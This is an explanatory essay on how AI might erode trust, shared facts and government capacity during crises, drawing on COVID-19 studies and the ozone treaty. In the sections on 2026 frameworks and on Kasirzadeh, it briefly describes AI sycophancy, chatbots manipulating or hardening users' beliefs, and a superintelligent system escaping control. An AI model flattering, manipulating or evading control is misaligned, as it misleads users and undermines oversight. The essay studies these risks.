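# How AI could weaken a society's ability to respond to a crisis

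## What a society must do in a crisis, and why AI might make it harder

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm a society directly, as when a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computers. It can also do harm indirectly, by leaving the society less able to handle dangers from other sources, such as a pandemic, a bank panic, an armed attack or another new technology. Researchers have studied this indirect harm under several names since about 2020. They draw on political science, psychology and disaster research as much as on computer science, and their work contains more argument than measurement.

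Scholars of crisis management usually define a crisis by three features: a serious threat, urgency and uncertainty. Crises are hard because these features occur together. A government can't wait until it knows more, so it has to make large decisions early, on evidence that may turn out to be wrong.

### Seven tasks

In an invented case, eleven people in three towns arrive at hospital over one weekend with drooping eyelids and slurred speech, and by Monday four of them need a ventilator. They have botulism, a paralysis caused by a bacterial toxin in badly preserved food. The source is a jarred sauce that supermarkets in nine countries sell under their own labels, but nobody has yet identified the illness or the sauce. An antitoxin exists, though no country holds much of it. It stops the paralysis from getting worse but does not reverse it, so more people die if treatment is delayed.

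Someone has to *notice* that the eleven cases are connected, which requires a duty doctor to report an odd patient and an official to read the report on a Sunday. Investigators have to *establish the facts*: what the illness is, what the patients ate, and whether somebody poisoned them on purpose, as people online already insist. The laboratory result will take days, and until it arrives, officials must *judge* the evidence they have. Nine of the eleven patients remember eating the sauce, but if that is a coincidence, a recall will ruin an innocent manufacturer.

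Enough opposition parties, shops and members of the public must *agree* that the danger is real and a recall is justified, even if they disagree about food regulation. A minister with the legal power to order a recall must *decide* to use it. Inspectors, shop staff and clinics then have to *act*, clearing the shelves and getting antitoxin to patients. Much of the response also depends on people the minister can't command, who have to *cooperate*. Households must throw away jars they have paid for, rival companies must share delivery records, and neighbouring governments must lend antitoxin that their own citizens may need next week.

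In a real crisis, the tasks on this list repeat and happen out of order, as officials act on a guess, learn from the result and judge again. Considering the tasks separately is still useful because they fail for different reasons, and success at one does not make up for failure at another. For example, an accurate laboratory result achieves little if half the households believe the laboratory is lying.

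AI could help or hinder any of these seven tasks. Software that reads hospital records might connect the eleven patients by Saturday night. But a fabricated video of victims in a fourth town might send investigators to the wrong place, a chatbot might reassure a user who would rather keep the jar, and thousands of AI-written compensation claims might tie up the office that also runs the recall. All of this is plausible, but it is harder to say whether it would change the number of deaths.

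### A claim with two links

This indirect kind of harm fits the term "risk factor", which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A risk factor need not do that by itself, but it makes such a catastrophe more likely or reduces people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave humanity's future intact and still push the combatants towards biological or nuclear weapons. The same idea applies to disasters well short of extinction.

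Showing that AI is a risk factor through its effect on crisis response requires evidence that AI weakens some social condition, such as trust in health officials, and that a society with less of that condition responds worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that each step in a causal pathway needs its own argument, since evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. Here the two steps draw on different kinds of research. An experiment can show that a chatbot shifts people's opinions without showing whether that shift leads to more deaths in an epidemic. Researchers can compare countries to find out whether distrustful ones fared worse, but they would still need separate evidence that AI makes people distrustful.

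The sizes matter too. For small changes, the harm that AI does through any one condition is roughly a product:

*effect of AI on the response ≈ (effect of AI on the condition) × (effect of the condition on the response)*

Suppose, for illustration, that AI lowers the share of households who believe the food agency by 2 percentage points, and that each lost point leaves 1 percent more jars in kitchens. AI would then leave about 2 percent more jars in kitchens, which is a small change even though both links are real. A loss of 20 points would leave about 20 percent more. AI's total effect through social conditions is the sum of such effects across all of them, and some offset others because AI can strengthen a condition as well as weaken it. AI can also help or hinder a response directly, without changing any social condition first, as the software that reads hospital records would.

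Most of these conditions have established names. One is *epistemic security* ("epistemic" means related to knowledge). *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a society as epistemically secure when it can reliably fend off threats to how its members produce, share and weigh reliable information. A country can have plenty of information and still lack this security. In the botulism case, the real warning may reach every phone alongside four forged ones, and people may struggle to tell which is real.

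People often confuse two forms of polarisation. *Issue polarisation* is growing distance between groups' positions on policy or fact, as when one party wants strict food recalls and the other wants none. *Affective polarisation* is growing dislike and distrust between political groups, whatever their positions. Even if two parties agree on recalls, supporters of one might keep eating a recalled sauce because the minister who warned them about it belongs to the other. Reducing disagreement over policy may therefore not reduce the dislike.

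*State capacity* is a government's ability to make decisions and carry them out, and it depends on staff, money, expertise and legal authority. *Institutional resilience* is an institution's ability to keep working through a shock, recover from it and adapt. A food agency with three hundred inspectors and clear powers has capacity. If it loses its computers on Monday and is running a recall on paper by Tuesday, it is also resilient. An agency can have either quality without the other, as when a small agency recovers quickly from a shock but is still too small to do its job.

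The loan of antitoxin is a *collective action problem*, in which everyone gains if enough people contribute, but each has a reason to hold back. Every government would be safer if governments in the region pooled their stocks, but each would like to keep its own. Laws, habits of reciprocity and trust can all help solve such problems, so damage to trust may matter even when everyone has the facts right.

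### How the idea developed

Seger and colleagues first set out the argument in full in October 2020. The team, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute and the British government's defence laboratory, worked through six hypothetical crises with a mixed group of professionals. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* lists them as a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state campaign of fake news, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, the participants mapped who would interfere with information, who would try to contain the crisis, and where someone could intervene.

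Four weaknesses recurred in these maps: malicious or careless people can easily spread falsehoods; too much competes for people's attention, so essential messages don't reach their audience; closed communities form and reject whatever challenges them; and technology makes it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust. The workshops added to older worries about misinformation by connecting it to action. Members of a community are less likely to act together if they do not share a belief about what the crisis is, or about whether the proposed response would work. AI had a modest part in this account, mostly through recommendation algorithms and language software. Workshops can identify ways a response might fail, but they cannot show how often real responses fail in those ways. Elizabeth Seger has since taken the approach further in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), a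 report for the think tank Demos.

Two papers at a conference in Oxford in August 2022 focused on AI. One of them, *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), asks how AI might change science, cooperation, power, values, and the processes by which societies form beliefs and solve problems. It suggests that the technology could do damage even if nobody misuses it. If many groups with different causes all used effective persuasion tools, the public might split into communities with little to say to one another. People who know that persuasion and fabrication are everywhere may also stop trusting any source, including the good ones. The paper imagines a pandemic more virulent than COVID-19, in which groups spread falsehoods for their own ends, people take up dangerous practices, and health services are overwhelmed.

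They gave almost equal space to the possibility that AI would help. It might translate between negotiators, or help a country prove to others that its biology laboratories are doing nothing dangerous. In a companion piece, *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) described existing uses. Researchers had used machine learning to predict how Zika and the COVID-19 virus would spread, and relief workers could get maps from aerial photographs after a disaster. These are gains in three of the seven tasks, namely noticing, establishing facts and acting, and any estimate of AI's overall effect has to subtract them from the harm.

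Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, at the same conference, supplied the term "risk factor" and drew a diagram of the causes, with arrows from existing AI systems to known sources of catastrophe. In one path, social media recommendation systems increase polarisation, voters elect representatives who will not compromise, and a divided legislature fails to pass laws against pressing dangers. In another, governments would divert attention and money from other threats to an AI arms race. A third applies to pandemics, where quarantine and mass vaccination depend on public trust in the authorities. None of these paths requires the human-level AI that most writing on existential risk had assumed.

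They offered this as a hypothesis. They mostly set aside the benefits of AI and did not try to work out the net effect, so the diagram can show how AI might cause harm but not whether the harm outweighs the benefits. Some of its arrows are also better supported than others. It is close to common sense that pandemic measures work better when the public goes along with them, but the claim that recommendation systems polarise voters was open to dispute in 2022 and still is.

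*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how such damage might build up over time. Most earlier writers had imagined what Kasirzadeh calls a *decisive* catastrophe, a sudden event such as a superintelligent system escaping control. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller disruptions, none of them catastrophic, interact and wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The trigger may be modest, and AI need not be its source.

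This matters for the multiplication above, which works only while effects change smoothly. A hospital at 95 percent capacity copes, but at 105 percent it turns patients away. The same small increase in load can therefore do almost nothing or a great deal, depending on how full the hospital already was. If societies behave like that, several studies that each find a small effect would be less reassuring than they seem.

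Kasirzadeh supports the accumulative view with systems analysis, the study of how disturbances spread through connected parts, and with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment reinforce one another. The examples of real cascades include power grids and financial markets. It is much less clear whether democracies have similar thresholds, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where a critical threshold would lie. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test in advance, because a record of recovering from five shocks doesn't show whether a society is resilient or would fail at the next one.

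### Two frameworks from 2026

By 2026, researchers had enough experiments with AI models to begin sorting the results by mechanism. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), whose thirty authors include Seger and Kasirzadeh, names three mechanisms by which AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

One mechanism is *persuasion and manipulation*. This includes deliberate political manipulation and unintended harm from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Another is *cognitive offloading*, the use of an outside aid for mental tasks such as remembering or weighing evidence. People have long done this with notebooks and calculators, but Yang and colleagues think that offloading to AI is qualitatively different and that human abilities may decline as a result. The remaining mechanism is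 *feedback loops*. People absorb ideas from AI models and publish text that reflects them, developers train new models on that text, and the range of ideas narrows.

Yang and colleagues expect the three to amplify one another. For example, a person who has stopped weighing evidence is presumably easier to persuade. They also think AI could improve human reasoning more than any earlier tool, though not by default. It is far from settled how much harm to expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* finds limited evidence about how large the effects of AI manipulation will become. Some studies find that tailoring a message to its reader adds about 3 percentage points to its persuasive effect, and others find little or nothing.

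These mechanisms mainly affect how a society establishes facts, judges them and reaches agreement. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) covers deciding and acting. It describes government as a loop, an idea that political scientists developed in the 1960s. Citizens send in votes, complaints, petitions and court cases (input). Officials, legislators and judges turn these into decisions (processing). The government then announces and explains its decisions, so that citizens can contest them and adjust what they ask for next (feedback). The loop works only if input affects decisions and citizens can understand the feedback.

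Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues find seven points at which AI could disrupt a society's response to a crisis. Reliance on a few similar models could narrow the ideas in public debate, and personalised, agreeable assistants could harden each user's beliefs. AI-written submissions could overwhelm public offices, and plausible content could appear faster than anyone can check it. Nobody may be able to reconstruct how an AI system reached an official decision, and governments that buy AI could import the values its developer built in. Power could also concentrate among those who control AI, as states come to depend less on their citizens' work and consent.

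One of their examples shows why they look at whole institutions and not at single AI outputs. A public consultation has strict identity checks, so every comment comes from a real citizen. Officials have long read a careful, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares and knows something. Once most people use AI to write their letters, fluency no longer indicates either, and officials misread the public even though no single letter is false or improper. Safer models would therefore solve only part of the problem, because a model that behaves exactly as its developer intends still makes it easy to flood an office with letters.

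The framework also corrects an earlier argument by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, which relied on "filter bubbles", the idea that algorithms show people only what they already believe. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues judge that fear overstated. They cite research in which algorithms had little effect compared with other factors, and people met less political segregation online than in their face-to-face networks. They worry more about chatbots, which answer a user's particular doubts in private and may remember them for months. Chatbots could well behave differently from earlier algorithms, but this newer worry should be treated with caution because the fear of filter bubbles also seemed plausible.

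They say plainly that weaker institutions lead to worse crises, because a society whose public consensus and law enforcement have eroded loses some of its capacity to coordinate against more advanced dangers. Most of their evidence, however, concerns AI's effect on institutions. The better evidence on how weak institutions affect a crisis response comes from past crises, most of which had little to do with AI.

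### The view that societies adapt

There is a serious argument that societies will adapt to AI. Printing and the internet also flooded societies with cheap and unreliable material, and institutions developed new procedures and oversight in response. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raise this objection themselves and connect it with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that complex societies adjust better through many local decisions than through central design. On this view, people will learn which sources to discount, companies will sell ways to check content, and attempts to prevent the damage in advance will mostly misjudge it.

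*Exploring epistemic security*, published in the International Security Journal, starts from the observation that good information has never been easier to obtain, so the public should in theory be well equipped to make an informed response to a crisis. The paper questions whether people will recognise good information when they have it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a recent example of a government adapting quickly to a harm from AI, with the help of AI. In 2024, advertisements with deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of public figures were spreading on social media in Taiwan. The government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens wanted platforms to be liable for such advertisements, and a law making them liable passed with support from several parties. Impersonation advertisements fell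 by 94 percent within a year, though the timing alone does not prove that the law caused the fall. The account may also not be impartial, since one of the paper's authors, Audrey Tang, is Taiwan's former digital minister.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that AI may give institutions years to adjust where earlier technologies gave them decades, and that it may also erode their capacity to adjust. The first claim is somewhat persuasive, but the second is conditional, as they acknowledge. It rests on Daron Acemoglu's economic argument that concentrated profits from AI also weaken the political means of correcting AI's course. Nobody has yet measured whether institutions adjust faster than AI erodes their capacity to do so.

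Societies eventually adapted to the printing press, but that history does not show that they handled every plague and war well in the meantime. A society can adapt to a technology over thirty years and still respond badly to an emergency in the tenth year. The optimists could therefore be right about the long run even if AI makes the next few crises worse.

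## What past crises show about trust, division and government capacity

The second link of the claim is that societies with less trust, deeper divisions or weaker governments do worse in a crisis. Researchers can test this without studying AI. COVID-19 is their largest test because the same virus reached nearly every country within months and harmed some far more than others.

### Trust in government and in other people

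*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. More than 4 in every 1,000 people had died of COVID-19 in Bulgaria, Namibia and Bolivia, but 2 or fewer in nearby Turkey, Angola and Colombia. The researchers first adjusted each country's infection rate for differences in seasons, altitude, income, population density and past exposure to related viruses. They then tested 28 characteristics, one at a time, to see whether each could account for the remaining differences.

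Two kinds of trust stood out as more common in countries with fewer infections: confidence in the national government and the belief that "most people can be trusted". Denmark has higher levels of trust than about three quarters of the countries. If trust caused the difference, raising every country to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9 percent for trust in government (uncertainty interval 5.7 to 17.8) or 40.3 percent for trust in other people (24.3 to 51.4).

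Trust was not linked to the share of infected people who died, which depended mostly on age. This makes sense if trust works by changing behaviour. Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated a larger share of their people.

The 40 percent is probably too high for the effect of trust alone. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and a test of one characteristic at a time can't separate the effect of trust from theirs. The infection counts are also rough, because the team had to model them from deaths, hospital records and reported cases. For Afghanistan, the estimate is 988 infections per 1,000 people, with an interval from 507 to 1,111.

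Regions within Europe are easier to compare than countries across the world. *Why does COVID-19 kill more in some places than in others?* (Charron, Lapuente and Rodríguez-Pose, 2022) compares excess deaths in up to 165 regions of 20 countries during the first 27 weeks of 2020. Excess deaths are deaths from any cause above the average for the same weeks in the previous five years. The excess ranged from about 60 percent in Madrid to below zero in parts of Lithuania, and averaged 5.1 percent. For each extra point of trust in parliament, on a scale from 1 to 10, a region's excess was 5.4 percentage points lower. The figure for trust in other people was the same.

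Suppose that AI had lowered trust in parliament by a tenth of a point in a region of 2.35 million people, the average population in the sample. If the link between trust and deaths is causal, a rough calculation suggests that about 65 more people would have died there in the first wave, compared with about 12,000 deaths in a normal half-year. A fall of a whole point would mean about 650 more deaths, but a fall that size would be very large for a regional average.

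### Political division

The European evidence on division is weaker. Charron and colleagues measured the gap in trust between people who support the governing parties and people who support the opposition, which is close to affective polarisation. The gap did not predict excess deaths by itself, and was close to statistical significance (p = 0.06) in only one model, which also included both kinds of trust. Distance between parties on the left–right scale did not predict excess deaths either, although distance over European integration did. An earlier version, *Uncooperative Society, Uncooperative Politics or Both?* (Charron, Lapuente and Rodriguez-Pose, 2020), gave polarisation "a significant role", but the published paper calls the evidence for this weak.

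*Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) matched 2017 voter records from Florida and Ohio to 538,159 deaths between 2018 and 2021. It compared the number of people who died in each party, age group and county with the number expected from 2018 and 2019 deaths.

Until the end of March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine, Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates. The Republican rate was 0.9 percentage points lower, which is within the margin of error. From April to December 2021, deaths were about 26 percent above normal among Republicans and about 18 percent above normal among Democrats, a gap of 7.7 percentage points (6.0 to 9.3). The gap was widest in counties with lower vaccination rates.

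The timing of the gap in excess deaths between Republicans and Democrats suggests that vaccination played a part, but Wallace and colleagues had no record of who was vaccinated. Most of the gap came from Ohio, and among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate over the pandemic. The estimate has also shrunk since the working paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which put the gap after vaccines arrived at 10.4 points.

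Part of the gap may have little to do with COVID-19. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) followed Americans who were teenagers in the 1990s. Between 2020 and 2022, the conservatives were more likely than the liberals to die of internal causes, such as heart disease and cancer, and COVID-19 did not account for all of the difference. In a separate survey, people on the right trusted their own doctors less. Wallace and colleagues' method removes any gap that existed in 2018 and 2019, but not one that widened later. A growing split over medicine would still be a harm caused by political division, but a better pandemic response could not have prevented it.

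Comparing voters of two parties also misses any harm that division does to both. If a quarrel among politicians delays a mask rule, supporters of both parties catch the virus. Comparing places can reveal this kind of harm. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* (2022) reports that between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning ones. Wallace and colleagues found no gap between individual voters of the two parties in roughly the same months. The two results are compatible if the risk of death then depended on where people lived, but counties also differ in ways that no study fully adjusts for.

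Bollyky, Castro and colleagues made a similar comparison of US states in *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (2023). States where more people trusted one another had fewer infections and deaths, and states with more Republican voters did worse. The governor's party made no difference. That suggests residents' behaviour mattered more than which party governed, although states that imposed protective rules had fewer infections.

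### Why preparedness scores predicted so little

In October 2019, a few weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of research organisations published the Global Health Security Index. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and their "risk environment", meaning political, social and economic conditions that make a country vulnerable. The United States ranked first but went on to have one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

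Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither the Global Health Security index nor the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation predicted how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people died. Bollyky and colleagues also found no link across the 177 countries they studied. Within the United States, Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, compared two indices of state preparedness with deaths in 2020. Higher scores were mostly either unrelated to deaths or associated with more of them.

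Some of this was a problem of measurement. Countries with high scores tend to have older people, who are likelier to die of COVID-19, and they also count their dead more thoroughly. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, corrected for both in 183 countries by calculating a ratio for each:

*mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the US rate*

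Countries with higher index scores had slightly more excess deaths before adjusting for age (a correlation of +0.11), but fewer after adjusting (−0.39). Among countries of similar income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

This defence of the index is fragile because it relies on one institute's estimates of excess deaths. To its credit, the team reported that the link disappeared when it used estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist. The team also had a stake in the result. CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* lists the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, among the team members' employers.

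The relationship between countries' scores and their deaths also depends on when researchers stop counting. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared the two in the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of +0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths per person (−0.55).

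Another problem is that the score partly measures wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. But rich countries averaged 58 points and emerging economies 47, and within each group the link mostly lost statistical significance, so the score was of little help in comparing one rich country with another.

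A list of a country's resources does not show whether the country will use them. Ledesma and colleagues ranked the United States 41st among 57 high-income countries on their mortality ratio. They blame differing state responses, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages from officials. Other countries started with little and improved quickly. Experts from the GHS Index team later wrote that countries had built capacity "on the fly". This fits the view that institutions adapt, which no score from 2019 could have captured.

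The evidence that state capacity matters is more mixed than the evidence for trust. The risk environment was the only category of the index that still predicted deaths with all three sets of estimates, and within it, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio in the main analysis. But across the 177 countries that Bollyky and colleagues studied, government effectiveness had no significant link with infections or with the fatality rate, and Charron and colleagues found none between the quality of regional government and excess deaths.

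Anyone who builds an index of resilience, including resilience to AI, faces the same problems. The food agency with three hundred inspectors would score well, but the score would not measure whether a minister would dare to order the recall. A useful index would have to distinguish between countries of similar wealth, and its makers would have to decide in advance which outcome it should predict and by what date.

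### Correlation and cause

None of these researchers could assign trust or political parties at random, so each had to rule out other explanations as well as the data allowed.

| Study | Age | Wealth | Incomplete death counts | Reverse causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues, 177 countries | Adjusted the fatality rate, but not infections | Adjusted for national income first | Modelled infections and deaths | Some trust surveys date from the pandemic |
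| Charron and colleagues, European regions | Adjusted for life expectancy | Adjusted for regional income | Counted deaths from all causes | Most regional measures predate the pandemic |
| Wallace and colleagues, two US states | Compared people in the same age group | No direct adjustment | Counted all causes, from records covering about 84 percent of US deaths | Party records date from 2017 |
| Ledesma and colleagues, 183 countries | Built into the mortality ratio | Adjusted for national income | Modelled excess deaths | Got nearly the same result with 2019 scores |

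Differences in reporting quality can hide a benefit of trust. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) finds that countries where people trust health workers keep more complete records, possibly because more people come forward for tests. Official figures therefore make these countries look worse than they are. A poor choice of measure can also mislead. *The role of social capital in COVID-19 deaths* (2021) reports more deaths where social trust was higher, but it counts deaths per square kilometre, which makes any crowded province look worse.

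Reverse causation is harder to deal with because a crisis can move trust in either direction. Charron and colleagues cite a panel study in which Swedes became more trusting during the spring of 2020. The long-term effect may be the opposite. *Trump's Trade Policy, BREXIT, Corona Dynamics, EU Crisis and Declining Multilateralism* (2020) describes research by Aksoy and colleagues in which people who lived through an epidemic when young had less trust in political institutions for about two decades, especially under weak governments. By lowering trust, a badly handled crisis could leave a country less able to handle the next one.

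Using trust measured before the outbreak is the best way to keep the outbreak's own effect on trust out of the results. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2024) uses surveys from 2002 to 2018 and still finds lower mortality where trust was higher. Similar results turn up across countries, European regions and US states, so trust probably did help, though how much is much less certain.

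### When people trust bad advice

Trust could also make a response worse. People who trust their government will follow it even when it is wrong, and may worry too little when it tells them not to worry. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review of 12 papers, includes evidence that trusting people saw less risk and that governments in high-trust countries were slower to impose restrictions.

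Sweden's government, the usual example, relied mainly on recommendations, which Charron and colleagues think was possible because Swedes trust one another. Sweden's death rate in the first wave of Covid-19 was several times that of Norway or Finland, but its excess mortality over the whole pandemic was low by European standards. Sweden can therefore be cited as evidence for either side, depending on the period.

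Brazil is a clearer case. President Jair Bolsonaro played down the danger, and Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024) found in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* that excess deaths peaked higher in municipalities where he won a larger share of the vote. Votes are an imperfect measure of trust, and these municipalities may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if his supporters believed him.

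Trust in government may not make good policies work better. Zaki, Nicoli and colleagues found in *In trust we trust* (2022) that strict measures did much to reduce excess deaths. But according to *Does Government Trust Matter?* (2025), they could not confirm that such measures worked better where people trusted the government. Their explanation is that people in high-trust countries are used to more freedom and resent losing it.

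A loss of trust caused by AI would therefore not always be harmful. If a chatbot had persuaded Brazilians in April 2020 that their president was wrong about the virus, trust in the government would have fallen, and some of the people who died would probably have lived. A society needs people to trust sources that deserve it, and surveys of general trust do not measure whether they do.

### The ozone treaty

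The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, is perhaps the most successful international response to a danger created by technology. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within about five years, but other uses kept growing.

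In 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. An American satellite had recorded the same loss, but its software had flagged the readings as probable errors. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, although scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole. As the evidence grew, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the agreement. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

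The negotiators did not depend on high trust, and several other conditions mattered more. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined during the Cold War, and American industry had spent a decade disputing the science.

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. DuPont, the largest, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. It could expect to sell substitutes, and American producers preferred a worldwide rule to one that bound only them. The US Environmental Protection Agency also estimated that controls would pay for themselves many times over, even if the United States acted alone. The US Senate, which often rejects or ignores treaties, voted 83 to 0 to ratify the Montreal Protocol.

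The treaty also addressed the collective action problem. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined after that. A two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on listed chemicals for all members without new ratification, so they could update the rules as the science advanced.

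Cheating on the CFC ban was hard to hide because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

### What carries over to a technological crisis

Some of this evidence should apply to other kinds of crisis. When a response depends on millions of people doing something inconvenient, such as wearing a mask or throwing away a jar of sauce, it will probably go better if they believe the officials who ask and expect their neighbours to do the same. A government that looks well prepared before a crisis may still respond badly. The ozone treaty also shows that countries can cooperate without much trust if they can check on one another and lose something by staying out.

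The COVID-19 numbers do not carry over to other crises, because they come from the spread of an airborne virus, where each person's behaviour changed the risk to everyone nearby. If attackers used a flaw in common software to shut down power grids, a few hundred engineers might do most of the repair work, and public trust would matter less than whether rival companies shared what they had found. Most of the COVID-19 data were also collected before people could ask a chatbot whether to believe a minister, and nobody knows whether trust in government will affect behaviour in the same way now.

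AI lacks some of the features that made CFCs manageable. Like CFCs, the most capable AI models come from only a few companies. But anyone who has a model's files can copy them at almost no cost, and the copies can't be detected in the atmosphere as CFCs can. AI companies also have no safer substitute to sell. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough to allow thirteen years between the first warning and the treaty. In a crisis that unfolds over days, governments would have to rely on agreements they had already made.

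## Noticing the danger: limited attention and distraction

Trust, money and treaties don't help until somebody notices the danger. In the botulism case, noticing it depends on an official reading one report on a Sunday. The report may be accurate and still go unread because sixty others arrived the same morning.

Herbert Simon described this problem in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so a lot of information makes attention scarce, just as a lot of rabbits makes lettuce scarce. Most of the burden therefore falls on the reader, not the sender.

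Simon also argued that a new computer or department reduces the load on the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it passes on. Software that reads ten thousand hospital records meets this condition if it sends the duty officer one message, but not if it sends a two-page summary of every record, however good the summaries are.

### Worry and attention

The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed in 1991 that people also have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events. Elke Weber applied this idea to public risks. Her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people who worry more about one danger worry less about others.

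*What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (Weber, 2010) describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers planned their crops and rated how much they worried about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and the price of the harvest, from 0 to 10. They then planned again with a forecast of a bad season. Their worry about the climate rose, while their worry about politics fell even though nothing in politics had changed.

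COVID-19 allowed a much larger test. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. The group's conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), lists the data as about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to the virus rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. People who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about the climate too.

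Other evidence from the pandemic mostly fits this pattern. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little decline in concern about climate change. But University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reports that web searches on environmental issues had fallen to new lows by that summer. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), however, cites research in which worry about the climate also fell during the pandemic, as well as during armed conflicts.

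Noticing a danger depends more on attention than on worry. A woman who lives by a river can be as worried about floods as ever and still miss a flood warning because she is following news of a war. A survey about her concerns would not detect this lapse in attention.

Weber describes another habit, the "single action bias", in which people who take one step against a danger tend not to take a second. For example, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or to buy crop insurance. Some of them may have needed insurance less. But if the bias is real, one visible measure could stop people worrying while the danger remains.

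### Why governments react late and then too much

A government has enough staff to follow thousands of subjects at once, but its leaders can deal with only a few. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that American politicians have too much information, because lobbyists, agencies and think tanks supply it without being asked. A warning that leaders would act on in a quiet month might therefore get no response in a busy one.

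Jones and Baumgartner's *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005) turns this into a model that other researchers can test. A careful government would combine everything it monitors into an index, giving more weight to the more reliable and relevant indicators:

*index = (weight 1 × indicator 1) + (weight 2 × indicator 2) + …*

It would then adjust its policy whenever the index moved. If no single indicator dominated, the policy changes would follow a bell curve, with many moderate changes and very few extreme ones. This follows from the central limit theorem, which applies to sums of many separate quantities.

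Jones and Baumgartner think decision-makers focus on one indicator and neglect the rest. Errors build up until nobody can ignore them, and then policy changes abruptly. For instance, American officials had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

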